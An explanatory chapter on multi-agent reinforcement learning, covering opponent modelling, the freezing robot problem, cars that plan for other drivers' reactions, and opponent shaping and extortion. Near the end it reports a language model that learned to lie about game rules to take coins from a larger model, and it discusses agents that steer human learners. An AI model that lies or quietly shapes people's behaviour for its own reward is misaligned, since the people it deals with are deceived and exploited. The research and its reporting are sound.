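Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort methods for dealing with a changing co-player into five groups: ignore, forget, respond to target opponents, learn opponent models, and theory of mind. They illustrate the groups with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The figures below use the same payoffs as before.

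An agent that ignores the problem assumes that its co-player's behaviour is fixed. In fictitious play, a method from 1951, the agent counts how often the co-player has chosen each action and plays a best response to those frequencies. This works well against a co-player who cooperates at random a quarter of the time, where defecting earns 2 a round on average and cooperating earns 0.75. If the co-player then switches to tit-for-tat, the agent's defections bring defections in return, so it earns 1 a round when steady cooperation would earn 3. The agent will never detect this mistake from its counts, because it sees only a co-player that always defects, and defecting is the best response to such a co-player.

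Agents in the "forget" group give more weight to recent experience. One algorithm, WoLF-PHC, learns slowly while it is doing well and quickly while it is doing badly. It is designed to settle on a stable policy against a copy of itself, but it loses that guarantee against other kinds of co-player. Forgetting helps if a co-player's habits drift, but not in the tit-for-tat example, because the recent rounds also contain only defection.

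A designer who knows what sort of co-player to expect can prepare the agent for it. Minimax-Q, which Littman used for soccer, prepares the agent for the worst possible opponent. Other methods give the agent a list of likely strategies, such as tit-for-tat and Pavlov, and the agent works out during play which one it is facing. This is efficient if the list includes the co-player's strategy, but the agent can barely adapt to a strategy that isn't on it.

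Agents can also learn a model from scratch. One algorithm, MDP-CL, plays random moves for a number of rounds, fits a Markov decision process to the co-player's responses, and solves it for the best policy. It then fits a second model to newer data. If the two models differ by too much, which suggests that the co-player has changed, it starts again. MDP-CL could learn how to deal with tit-for-tat, since its random moves include cooperation and it observes the responses. But random moves sacrifice reward, and the co-player has to keep the same strategy long enough for the agent to learn it.

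An agent can also learn a model of a co-player with neural networks. Papoudakis and colleagues describe an agent that runs its own policy network from the co-player's position and searches for the goal that best explains the co-player's moves. Other researchers train a separate network to represent the co-player, which is probably safer if the two agents behave differently.

### Reasoning about the other's reasoning

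The methods so far treat a co-player as something with habits. Theory-of-mind methods assume that the co-player is also trying to predict the agent.

Level-k reasoning is the simplest version. A level-0 player acts at random or out of habit, without thinking strategically. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player chooses the best response to level 1, and so on. (In a variant called the cognitive hierarchy, each player responds to a mixture of all the levels below.) Suppose a level-0 player of rock-paper-scissors always plays rock. Then level 1 plays paper, level 2 plays scissors, and level 3 plays rock. A level-3 player would therefore lose to a level-1 player. The extra reasoning hurts because the aim is to be exactly one level above the opponent.

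The prediction can also depend entirely on the assumption about level 0. In the lane merge, suppose a level-0 driver always holds speed. A level-1 car then waits, and a level-2 driver, expecting the car to wait, holds speed. If a level-0 driver instead brakes for anything that moves, a level-1 car edges in, and a level-2 driver, expecting this, brakes. Both chains of reasoning are consistent at every level, so the car needs evidence about how drivers behave, not more reasoning, to tell which one the driver is following.

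Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced a more general model, the interactive POMDP, in 2005. An ordinary POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) describes an agent that can't see the full state. The agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every observation. The interactive version adds models of the other agents to the state. In the lane merge, the hidden state would include whether the driver is paying attention, where the driver wants to go, and what the driver believes about the car. A model of the driver may contain models of the car, which may contain models of the driver.

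Designers have to cut off this nesting at some depth, and the computation required rises steeply with that depth. With M possible models at each level and ℓ levels, solving one interactive POMDP takes about as much work as solving M^ℓ ordinary ones. With ten models at each level, that is about a thousand POMDPs for three levels and a hundred thousand for five. Approximate methods can scale much further, and Hernandez-Leal and colleagues cite work with more than a thousand agents.

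### When obstacle treatment is enough

Given these drawbacks, an agent should avoid modelling another agent where it can. The clearest case is a co-player that doesn't respond to what the agent does. A train can't swerve around a car on the crossing, and its driver usually can't stop in time, so the car can ignore the driver when predicting the train's position. In the lane merge, treating the other driver as an obstacle does no harm if that driver is equally likely to yield whether or not the car edges in.

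In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent may not need to predict its opponent. Its equilibrium policy guarantees a minimum average result, known as the security level, whatever the opponent does. However, this policy can miss chances to exploit a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, random play only breaks even on average against a beginner who always plays rock, while an agent that modeled the beginner could win every time.

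When interests partly coincide, the guaranteed minimum can be poor. In the stag hunt it is 3, while hunting stag together earns 4. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1, while mutual cooperation earns 3. In the lane merge it is 0, because the car can always stay in its lane.

The third case is a crowd in which one agent has little effect. If 10,000 drivers are choosing between two roads, one driver's choice barely changes the traffic on either, so the driver can take the traffic forecast as given. This is no longer true when many of the cars run the same software, because the rule they share has a large effect on traffic even though each car's effect is tiny. If 3,000 of them see the same forecast and move to the quieter road together, that road becomes busy.

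Treating a co-player as an obstacle fails when it reacts to the agent, as in the merge. It can also fail when the co-player is learning, even if each encounter looks harmless. Drivers who discover that a car always backs off may stop yielding to it, and then last year's 80% figure will no longer be accurate. An agent can also choose its actions for their effect on what a co-player learns, which is called opponent shaping. Treating the co-player as an obstacle also fails when several joint plans are equally good. Two people who meet in a corridor can both pass on the left or both pass on the right, and neither can work out where the other will go without considering what the other expects.

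### The robot that froze

A robot moving through a crowd of pedestrians has a large effect on the few people nearby, unlike a driver choosing a road among many other drivers. In 2010, Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause described what they called the freezing robot problem. A robot crossing a busy room predicts each person's path separately, then looks for a route that avoids all of them. Predictions become less certain further ahead, so the area where each person might be keeps growing. Once these areas cover the room, the robot can't find a safe way forward, and it either stops or makes an unnecessary detour.

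Much of the earlier research tried to fix this with better predictions. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argued that better predictions alone wouldn't be enough, because even a robot with perfect predictions of people's paths would freeze in a dense enough crowd. Suppose several people are walking towards it shoulder to shoulder. Their predicted paths leave no gap, so the robot goes all the way around them, even though they would have moved apart to let it through. In one cafeteria run, a robot that didn't expect people to make room hit the wall while trying to avoid them. This is the same mistake as using the 30% figure in the lane merge.

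Trautman's solution was to predict the paths of the people and the robot together. The method, called interacting Gaussian processes, starts with a probability distribution over paths for each person and for the robot. It then assigns very low probability to any combination in which two paths come too close. In the combinations that remain likely, everyone gives way a little, and the robot uses its own predicted path as its plan.

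Trautman tested this in 488 runs in a dining hall at Caltech during peak hours. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the best version of the method performed about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that predicted people's movements without expecting them to cooperate behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A simpler planner that only reacted to whatever was nearby was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

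This is strong evidence that cooperation matters in dense crowds, though it comes from one university dining hall, where overhead cameras tracked the diners for the robot. It also suggests that a robot in a nearly empty corridor doesn't need to model cooperation. The method carries a risk because it relies on people giving way, and someone looking at a phone might not.

### Cars that plan for a reaction

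Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, applied a similar idea to driving. They started from the observation that cars which predict other drivers' paths and keep out of the way tend to be defensive and hard for other people to read. Their car instead assumes that the driver will respond to it, and that the response will be roughly the best one for the driver. Write x for the current situation, u_R and u_H for the actions of the robot car and the human driver, and R_R and R_H for their rewards. The car chooses

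$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\bigl(x, u_R, u_H^*(x, u_R)\bigr), \qquad u_H^*(x, u_R) \approx \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x, u_R, u_H).$$

The right-hand formula predicts the driver's response to each action the car might take, and the left-hand one picks the action with the best result given that response. If the car treated the driver as an obstacle, the predicted u_H would be the same for every u_R. Sadigh and colleagues obtained R_H with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour.

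The poster for that paper illustrates the difference with a merge. A car that treats the other driver as a moving obstacle plans conservatively and merges behind, while a car that plans for the driver's reaction merges ahead because it predicts that the driver will brake. In other situations, the car that planned for reactions blocked two lanes to get a driver to move into a third, and reversed slightly at an intersection to get a driver to go first. The optimisation produced the reversing because it changed what the driver was predicted to do; nobody had programmed it as a signal. In a user study, the car seemed able to bring about the intended responses.

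Drivers also differ in how readily they yield, so it helps to know which kind the car is facing. Suppose three quarters of drivers yield 90% of the time and the rest yield 10% of the time. The average is 70%, so a car that can't tell them apart earns 1 per attempt by always edging in. A car that can tell them apart edges in only for the first group, where each attempt is worth 7. It averages 5.25 over all drivers, so the information is worth up to 4.25 per driver. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) had a car probe for this information, for example by inching forward at an intersection to see how the other driver responded. Probing significantly outperformed passive observation, and the car was also more efficient than one that treated people as moving obstacles.

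People also do this. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of a driver who starts nudging into a lane so that the cars there slow down. It describes the approach as a leader–follower game, with the car leading and the driver following. This is a limitation because drivers can lead too. A driver who speeds up to close the gap is trying to influence the car, and the formula above leaves that out. The approach also raises the question of whose interests the car serves, since blocking two lanes may be efficient for its passenger, but the other driver never agreed to it.

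Drivers seem to prefer a car that responds to them. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports an experiment in a virtual reality driving simulator with three kinds of car: one that always yielded, one that never did, and one that responded to the driver in a familiar way. People had a more positive experience with the responsive car, but this doesn't show which car would have fewer crashes.

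Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues wrote in 2018 that driverless cars had traditionally treated human-driven vehicles as moving obstacles. Companies have since worked on how cars interact with other road users. In 2023, Waymo researchers published MotionLM, which predicts the joint movements of several road users and can predict how some will move given another's path. But a published prediction model doesn't show how a company's cars use it to plan, and outsiders can't easily tell how much today's driverless taxis rely on other drivers making room. A car could also learn some of this give-and-take from self-play in simulation, without an explicit model of human drivers.

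### Agents that learn without modelling each other

Results from games seem to point the other way. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) found that independent learners, which treat their teammates as part of the environment, often do very well, even though they might be expected to do badly when all of them are learning at once. Each agent controlled one unit in a team fighting the built-in opponent of the video game StarCraft II. They compared independent learning with centralised training, in which a critic (a network that estimates how well things are going, and is needed only during training) has information from the whole team. The independent learners matched or beat the leading centralised methods on several hard maps. On one map, "corridor", they won 80% of games, while a centralised version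 of the same algorithm won none.

The algorithm was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which uses clipping to limit how much a policy gains from changing a lot in one update. This fits the earlier point that the environment changes slowly when co-players learn slowly, but Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate of an unclipped method didn't have the same effect. They suggest that clipping may prevent occasional disastrous updates. The agents also shared one set of network weights, so they weren't fully independent.

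Yu, Velu and colleagues tuned both versions carefully in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (2021), and the large gap on the corridor map disappeared. They also tested Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, in which players see each other's cards but not their own and have to give each other hints.

| Task | Independent PPO | PPO with a centralised critic |
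|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, "corridor" | 98.4% won | 100% won |
| StarCraft, 27 units against 30 | 69.5% won | 93.8% won |
| Hanabi, two players | 24.00 points | 23.89 points |
| Hanabi, five players | 20.75 points | 23.04 points |

Independent learning kept up on most StarCraft maps and in two-player Hanabi, but fell behind in Hanabi as the number of players grew.

Later work helps to explain why independent learners do so well, and it reveals a weakness in the tests. Agents can win some of the games without seeing their teammates, so they don't need to model them. *SMACv2* (2022) describes agents that played the StarCraft tasks while seeing only their own identity number and the time step. They did worse overall than agents with normal observations, but they did equally well on the easy maps and still won some games on several of the hard ones.

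In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) built a game in which predicting other agents was the entire task. Four agents each chose an action and guessed what the others would choose, and they all received a reward for accurate guesses. Agents with memory scored 9.97, but agents with neither memory nor observations still scored 9.23. During training, the agents had settled on a convention about which actions to take, so they no longer needed to work out what the others would do. When the researchers replaced two of the four with agents following fixed rules, the scores fell to 4.80 with memory and 4.62 without memory or observations.

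The same kind of network could learn to predict others when the task required it. In another version, agents trained from the start with two partners that repeated a cycle of actions, beginning at a random point each time, so a convention didn't help. Networks with memory learned to recognise the cycles, and agents without observations failed.

*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) examined 37 scenarios from widely used cooperative tests and found that agents needed memory to do well in only 43% of them. If an agent can do well by reacting to what it currently sees, its success is little evidence that it can predict a teammate's actions from the teammate's past behaviour.

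Giving a learner joint information doesn't guarantee coordination. Atif and Atif (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, studied two predators chasing two prey on a grid. Centralised predators, which learned a value for every combination of their two actions, coordinated no more than independent ones. Each chose its move by averaging over everything its partner might do, which discarded much of the joint information. When both instead followed the best joint action, they caught faster prey 42% sooner on a small grid with unlimited stamina. This didn't help on a larger grid, because in most cases they had never tried the best joint action. A single predator could also catch prey alone, so the task didn't require much teamwork.

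The number of action combinations is a general problem for joint learning. Wong, Bäck and colleagues point out in *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that every additional agent enlarges the space to be learned. If each agent has five actions, two agents have 25 joint actions and ten have almost ten million.

The better method also depends on the kind of game. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) compared 16 training algorithms in mixed-motive settings. Independent learners matched or beat centralised training where the game rewarded sustained reciprocity, while centralised training did better where agents had to coordinate or stop each other from free-riding. The proposed explanation is that independent learners find reciprocal arrangements step by step from their own rewards, and that centralised training disrupts this process.

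These results do show that agents which learn together can often manage without explicit models of each other, since training adjusts them to one another. This is useful to a developer who controls the whole team. It is much weaker evidence that a self-driving car can manage without a model of an unfamiliar driver, because the two have had no chance to settle on a convention.

### Models that go wrong

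A model learned from one co-player can be dangerous to use against another. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe a 2007 poker experiment by Michael Johanson and colleagues in which strategies built to exploit one opponent did very well against that opponent but poorly against others. Johanson's group responded with a more cautious method, which assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p and may do something different with probability 1 − p. The designer sets p according to how much to trust the model. Setting p to 1 gives a best response to the model, and setting it to 0 gives an equilibrium strategy.

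The same idea works for the lane merge. Suppose the car's model predicts an 80% chance that the driver will yield, but the designer gives the model only an 80% chance of being right and assumes the driver won't yield if it is wrong. The combined probability of yielding is 64%, just below the required 2/3, so the car waits. Waiting gives up an average gain of 4 if the model is right, but avoids an average loss of 5 if the car is in the city where drivers yield half the time.

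Some errors are harder to allow for. Lin and colleagues point out that an agent's data about learning co-players come partly from policies those co-players no longer use. They also note that two agents modelling each other face a regress. Cutting it off at a fixed depth makes the calculation possible, but a level-2 agent then assumes that everyone else reasons at a lower level, so two level-2 agents will be wrong about each other.

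### The grain of truth problem

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer's *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993) gives a sufficient condition for agents to learn about each other. In its model, players of a repeated game start with beliefs about each other's policies, update them by Bayes' rule, and always play a best response to their current beliefs. If each player's initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning some positive probability, however small, on the policies the others are really using, then the players' predictions eventually become accurate and play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

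This requirement is harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose the two delivery robots at the doorway each earn 1 if exactly one advances and 0 otherwise. Both use fictitious play, so each models the other as advancing with some fixed probability. Each initially estimates that the other is slightly more likely to wait, so both advance and neither gets through. Each then estimates that the other is more likely to advance, so both wait. Then both advance again, and this goes on forever.

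Each robot's estimate settles at about 50%, which is how often the other robot advances, but they never get through the door. They would get through half the time if each tossed a coin to decide whether to advance. If one of them always advanced, without modelling anything, the other would learn to wait after a single failure.

Neither robot's beliefs contained a grain of truth, because "alternate every round" is not a policy with a fixed probability. Adding that policy to the list of possibilities doesn't solve the problem, because a robot with a longer list responds differently, and its new policy then has to be on the other robot's list too. The robots need a set of policies that also contains the best responses of agents who are uncertain which policy in the set they are facing.

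In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein constructed a large set of this kind that includes every policy a computer can carry out. The main difficulty is that two programs that predict each other can run into a contradiction, for instance if one always does the opposite of what the other predicts. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein avoided this with a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The oracle may answer at random when a definite answer would be contradictory.

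Even with the grain of truth, agents that maximise expected reward can do badly in an unknown environment because they may stop exploring too early. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that agents converge to approximate equilibria if they use Thompson sampling, picking a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acting on it for a while. A computer can approximate the oracle as closely as desired, but the proof shows that a solution exists without giving a practical way to build one.

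More recent theory treats an agent as part of the world it predicts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, describes idealised agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent can be uncertain about what it will do, and can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, it may expect to earn 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a sound way to decide, since the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's.

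An agent that could read its co-player's code wouldn't have to infer the co-player's policy from behaviour. Lin and colleagues describe a program called FairBot, which cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma if and only if it can prove that its co-player will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, each one's choice depends on the other's, but Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that both find the proof and cooperate. No general method can prove what an arbitrary program will do, so Lin and colleagues had a language model read the co-player's code and write a response to it. This worked in several small coordination games and in a simple foraging game. But the approach requires agents to show each other their code, and a seller's agent has good reason not to show a buyer's agent the lowest price it will accept.

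## Acting on how other agents learn

An agent that only predicts a co-player's behavior treats that behavior as fixed. If the co-player is learning, the agent can also influence what the co-player learns. Most research on this uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where ordinary learning leads to a bad result for both players.

### Why two learners end up defecting

Suppose the co-player cooperates with a fixed probability p. With the payoffs used so far, cooperating earns 3p a round on average, and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p. Defecting earns 1 + p more, whatever p is. An agent that treats its co-player as fixed therefore learns to defect more often, and so does a co-player that learns in the same way. Both then drift towards earning 1 a round instead of 3. Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites saw this happen with small neural networks in 1996.

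Cooperation can earn more than defection if the co-player reciprocates. Suppose the co-player cooperates 90% of the time after the agent cooperates and 10% of the time after the agent defects. Steady cooperation then earns 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 a round, and steady defection earns 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4. If reciprocity is weaker, with rates of 60% and 40%, cooperation earns only 1.8 and defection earns 2.6. Untrained agents act more or less at random, so neither gives the other a reason to cooperate.

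### LOLA, step by step

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a learner, LOLA, that takes the co-player's next learning step into account. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the parameters of the two policies (the numbers that determine them, such as network weights), and V₁ and V₂ for the two expected returns. An ordinary learner, usually called a naive learner, treats θ₂ as fixed and moves its own parameters in the direction that raises its return fastest:

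$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$$

The gradient ∇ gives the direction, and δ is the size of the step. LOLA assumes that the co-player is a naive learner with step size η, so that its next update will be

$$\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2).$$

This update depends on θ₁, because what pays for the co-player depends on how the agent behaves. LOLA therefore tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its return after the co-player has learned. For small updates, this adds one term to the ordinary rule:

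$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 + \delta\eta\,\bigl(\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1\bigr)^{\!\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$$

The new term multiplies how much the agent would gain from a change in the co-player's policy by how much a change in the agent's own policy would alter what the co-player learns.

To see what the term does, suppose the co-player currently cooperates half the time at random, and the agent can adjust only r, the strength of its reciprocity. The agent cooperates with probability (1 + r)/2 after the co-player cooperates and (1 − r)/2 after the co-player defects, so r = 0 is a coin toss and r = 1 is tit-for-tat. Whatever r is, the agent cooperates half the time overall and earns an average of 2.25 a round. The ordinary gradient is therefore zero, and a naive learner does not learn to reciprocate.

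But r affects what the co-player learns. If the co-player cooperates slightly more, its average reward changes at a rate of 3.5r − 1.5, so it learns to cooperate if r is above about 0.43 and to defect if r is below that. At r = 0, the agent would gain at a rate of 3.5 from extra cooperation by the co-player, and raising r strengthens the co-player's incentive to cooperate at the same rate. LOLA's extra term is the product of these two rates, 3.5 × 3.5 = 12.25 before multiplying by the step sizes, so the LOLA agent starts to reciprocate.

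Foerster and colleagues tested this with payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 a round and pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06. The LOLA learners played tit-for-tat 81.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for the naive learners. When the LOLA learners estimated their gradients from sampled games, their tit-for-tat rate fell to 66.4%.

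LOLA also outscored a naive learner when they played each other, −1.28 to −1.54. The naive learner still benefited from being shaped, since it earned only −1.99 against another naive learner. A more elaborate version of LOLA, which assumed that its co-player used LOLA, gained nothing from that assumption against ordinary LOLA.

### What the shaper needs to know

LOLA needs the co-player's parameters, rewards and learning rule, and a company is unlikely to give a rival any of these. Foerster and colleagues tried estimating the parameters from observed actions. In their Coin Game, a red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a grid, and each loses 2 points whenever the other takes a coin of its colour. About 80% of the coins the LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when they had access to each other's parameters, compared with about 60% when they used estimates.

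LOLA also models other LOLA learners incorrectly. *COLA* (2022) calls its behaviour "arrogant" because each LOLA agent assumes that it can shape a naive co-player without having to adapt to being shaped itself.

Researchers have removed these requirements in several ways. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) replaces the co-player's parameters with its beliefs, which are fewer and change in a known way. M-FOS, which Chris Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, treats a series of games as one long game. The co-player updates its policy between games, and the shaper learns from its own total reward over the series, so it benefits from teaching the co-player something useful early. M-FOS doesn't need the co-player's learning rule, but in simple games it still observes the co-player's policy.

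*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) removed that requirement too. The agent observes only a long history of past games, which contains traces of how the co-player has been learning. The main difficulty is that a naive learner usually updates on many games at once, so one action in one game barely affects what it learns. The method credits each action with its effect on later rewards in all the parallel games, and adds up these small effects so that they don't vanish.

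Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* by having a neural network learn the update rule itself. Once trained, the rule (called DUOS) uses only the agent's own payoffs and what happened in its own matches. They ran it for 50 matches of 20 rounds against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma. At first, both cooperated about half the time. By the end, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%.

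Lee and colleagues then repeated each run with DUOS's policy fixed at its final version from the first match, and the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. Its cooperation in the original runs therefore came from how DUOS changed its policy over time. Against a copy of itself, DUOS reached mutual cooperation in 99.8% of the final rounds, but training had rewarded each copy with the average of both copies' returns, which gave them a direct reason to cooperate. The method didn't carry over to the Coin Game, where DUOS learned much like a naive learner.

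### Extortion

A fixed policy can also exploit a learner. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered a family of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that need to remember only the previous round. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, such a strategy can enforce a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs, whatever the co-player does. For an extortion strategy, with s₁ and s₂ as the long-run average payoffs of the extortioner and the co-player, the relationship is

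$$s_1 - 1 = \chi\,(s_2 - 1).$$

The 1 is the payoff for mutual defection, and χ is the extortion factor. At χ = 3, whenever the co-player gains 1, the extortioner gains 3. One strategy that achieves this is the following:

| What happened last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 (85%) |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 (50%) |
| Only the co-player cooperated | 7/26 (27%) |
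| Both defected | 0 |

Against the extortioner, a co-player that always defects earns 1. If it always cooperates, it earns 1.91, the most it can get, and the extortioner earns 3.73. A naive learner that improves its own return will therefore tend to become more cooperative, even though most of the benefit goes to the extortioner.

Extortion is closely related to reciprocity. Both make the co-player's payoff depend on its cooperation, but they divide the gains differently. *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* notes that an extortion strategy with an extortion factor of χ = 1 can be seen as tit-for-tat.

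Extortion fails against another extortioner. If both players enforce χ = 3, both equations hold only when each player's payoff is 1. Both would earn more by cooperating with each other, so extortion can lead to cooperation.

### How mutual extortion becomes cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues found that their learning-aware agents extorted naive learners. When two agents that had learned to extort then trained against each other, they learned that extortion doesn't work on every co-player, and both became cooperative. A mixed group of naive and learning-aware agents also learned to cooperate. A group of only learning-aware agents kept defecting, because without naive learners they didn't learn that they could influence a co-player.

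This also explains why LOLA works. LOLA models a naive learner that starts from the co-player's real policy. If it models only a few learning steps, the naive learner still resembles the co-player, so LOLA is partly responding to another shaper. With 20 steps, the modeled learner has moved too far from the co-player's real policy, and the LOLA agents try to extort each other, so both earn little.

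Deliberately including naive learners is awkward for a developer, and Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found a way to do without them in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They used sequence models, networks that read the whole history of a game before each move. Such a model can adapt to a co-player during a game while its weights stay fixed, which is known as in-context learning. Weis and colleagues expected this quick adaptation to serve as the naive learner, and the slower weight updates between games to do the shaping.

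The agents played 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. When only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator got −1. The agents played half their games against another learning agent and half against a simple opponent. Each simple opponent had five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they were facing.

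Weis and colleagues tried two training methods. One was A2C, a standard algorithm in which each agent treats the others as part of the environment. The other was their own, predictive policy improvement (PPI), in which the model learns to predict the game, simulates the next 15 rounds, and shifts towards actions that did well in simulation. On average over ten runs, the learning agents ended up cooperating with each other under both methods.

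Two variants of the experiment removed the need to work out who the opponent was. In one, the agents played only other learning agents. In the other, they still faced the mixture of opponents, but at the start of each game they received a simple opponent's exact probabilities or a label for a learning agent. In both variants, play collapsed into mutual defection.

Three further experiments tested the explanation step by step:

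1. An agent trained only against the simple opponents learned to identify each one and find a best response to it within a single game.
2. Weis and colleagues froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it. With A2C, the extortioner earned about 1.25 a round, more than mutual cooperation would pay. With PPI, it earned about 0.9, which is less than mutual cooperation but still the larger share.
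3. Two extortioners trained against each other became more cooperative, both within each game and over the course of training. With A2C this didn't always last, and some runs fell back into defection.

This is good evidence for the mechanism, because each step worked separately and removing the uncertainty about opponents removed the cooperation. But the evidence comes from small networks playing one game. Weis and colleagues suggest the result could extend to large language models, which already learn in context and train on very varied data, but didn't test any.

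The agents that learned to cooperate had also trained together. Results were less encouraging in Lee and colleagues' tournament, which included shapers from separate training runs. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Two of the older shapers had learned to go straight against naive learners, who give way. DUOS didn't give way to them, so the agents usually crashed.

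### Shaping between language models

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted the M-FOS approach to a small language model with two billion parameters. Two copies of the model played the prisoner's dilemma in games of 20 rounds. One copy, a naive learner, updated its weights after every game. The other, the shaper, updated only after five games, and its prompt included a running count of how often each outcome had occurred.

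Two naive learners ended up earning 1 each. When a shaper played a naive learner, the shaper earned 3.96 a round, which is almost the maximum in this version of the game and more than any fixed extortion strategy could get. The learner earned 0.10. It would have earned at least 1 by defecting every time, so learning left it worse off. During training, the shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady to keep the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it further. Giving a naive learner a similar count of outcomes didn't produce the effect.

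Shaping also helped in the stag hunt. Two naive learners mostly hunted hare and averaged 1.30 each, but when a shaper replaced one of them, both players hunted stag and earned 3.96 each. The shaper pursued its own reward in both games, and whether the learner benefited depended on the payoffs. In these tests, the models could only choose between two actions and couldn't talk.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, did let models talk. They first found that ordinary multi-agent training made several families of language model greedy, even those that had started out fairly cooperative. They then used Advantage Alignment, a shaping method that avoids LOLA's second derivatives, which are impractical for models of this size. An action's advantage A is how much better it turns out than the agent's average in that situation. At time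 t, Advantage Alignment trains agent 1 on

$$A_1(t) + \beta\gamma\Bigl(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_1(k)\Bigr)A_2(t),$$

where β sets the strength of the shaping. If recent rounds have gone well for agent 1, the sum is positive, and training favours actions that also help agent 2. If they have gone badly, training favours actions that hurt agent 2. The method needs the other agent's rewards during training, but not afterwards.

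In the prisoner's dilemma, models trained this way earned 2.96 a round out of a possible 3 against copies of themselves. Without the extra term they earned 1.0, even though they also trained against earlier versions of themselves. Those earlier versions evidently didn't provide the kind of variety that Weis and colleagues' random opponents did.

In another game, two models divided coins that were worth ten times as much to one of them as to the other. Each knew only its own hand in rock-paper-scissors, and the winning hand decided who valued the coins more. They exchanged messages and then made their claims. The table shows average earnings per round:

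| Model | Against a copy of itself | Against a greedy model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on its own reward (greedy) | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained on the sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Trained with Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 |

The models trained on the sum of both rewards cooperated almost perfectly with each other but were easy to exploit. Models trained with Advantage Alignment gained less from cooperation but were harder to exploit, and they took a larger share than the unconditionally cooperative models when the two were paired.

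Piche and colleagues also trained a model against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort. The trained model learned to lie about the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would say that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins, and the larger model accepted this. A new learner trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment model found nothing to exploit and learned to cooperate. But two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs produced greedy agents, and the method failed completely on a model from another family.

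### People who learn from a system

*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes laboratory experiments in which the learners were people, playing against computer programs that used either extortionate or generous strategies. Once people had learned how the programs behaved, they cooperated with both kinds at similar rates. More than half of the extortionate programs finished with a higher average score than mutual cooperation would have given them. Extortion beat generosity when the games were long enough and people knew they were playing a computer.

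A deployed system can influence what people learn without an explicit model of human learning. Suppose a company trains a sales agent on its total revenue from returning customers. If small early discounts teach customers to accept worse offers later, training will reinforce the discounts because of that effect. The same training could teach the agent to be honest, if customers come back to honest sellers. The developer can't tell from rising revenue alone which has happened.

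Lee and colleagues' freezing test could help detect shaping. A developer could give some users a frozen policy and others one that keeps adapting, and see whether the two groups of users behave differently. But the test would miss a fixed extortion strategy, which steers learners without changing. To catch that, the developer would also have to check how the gains are divided.

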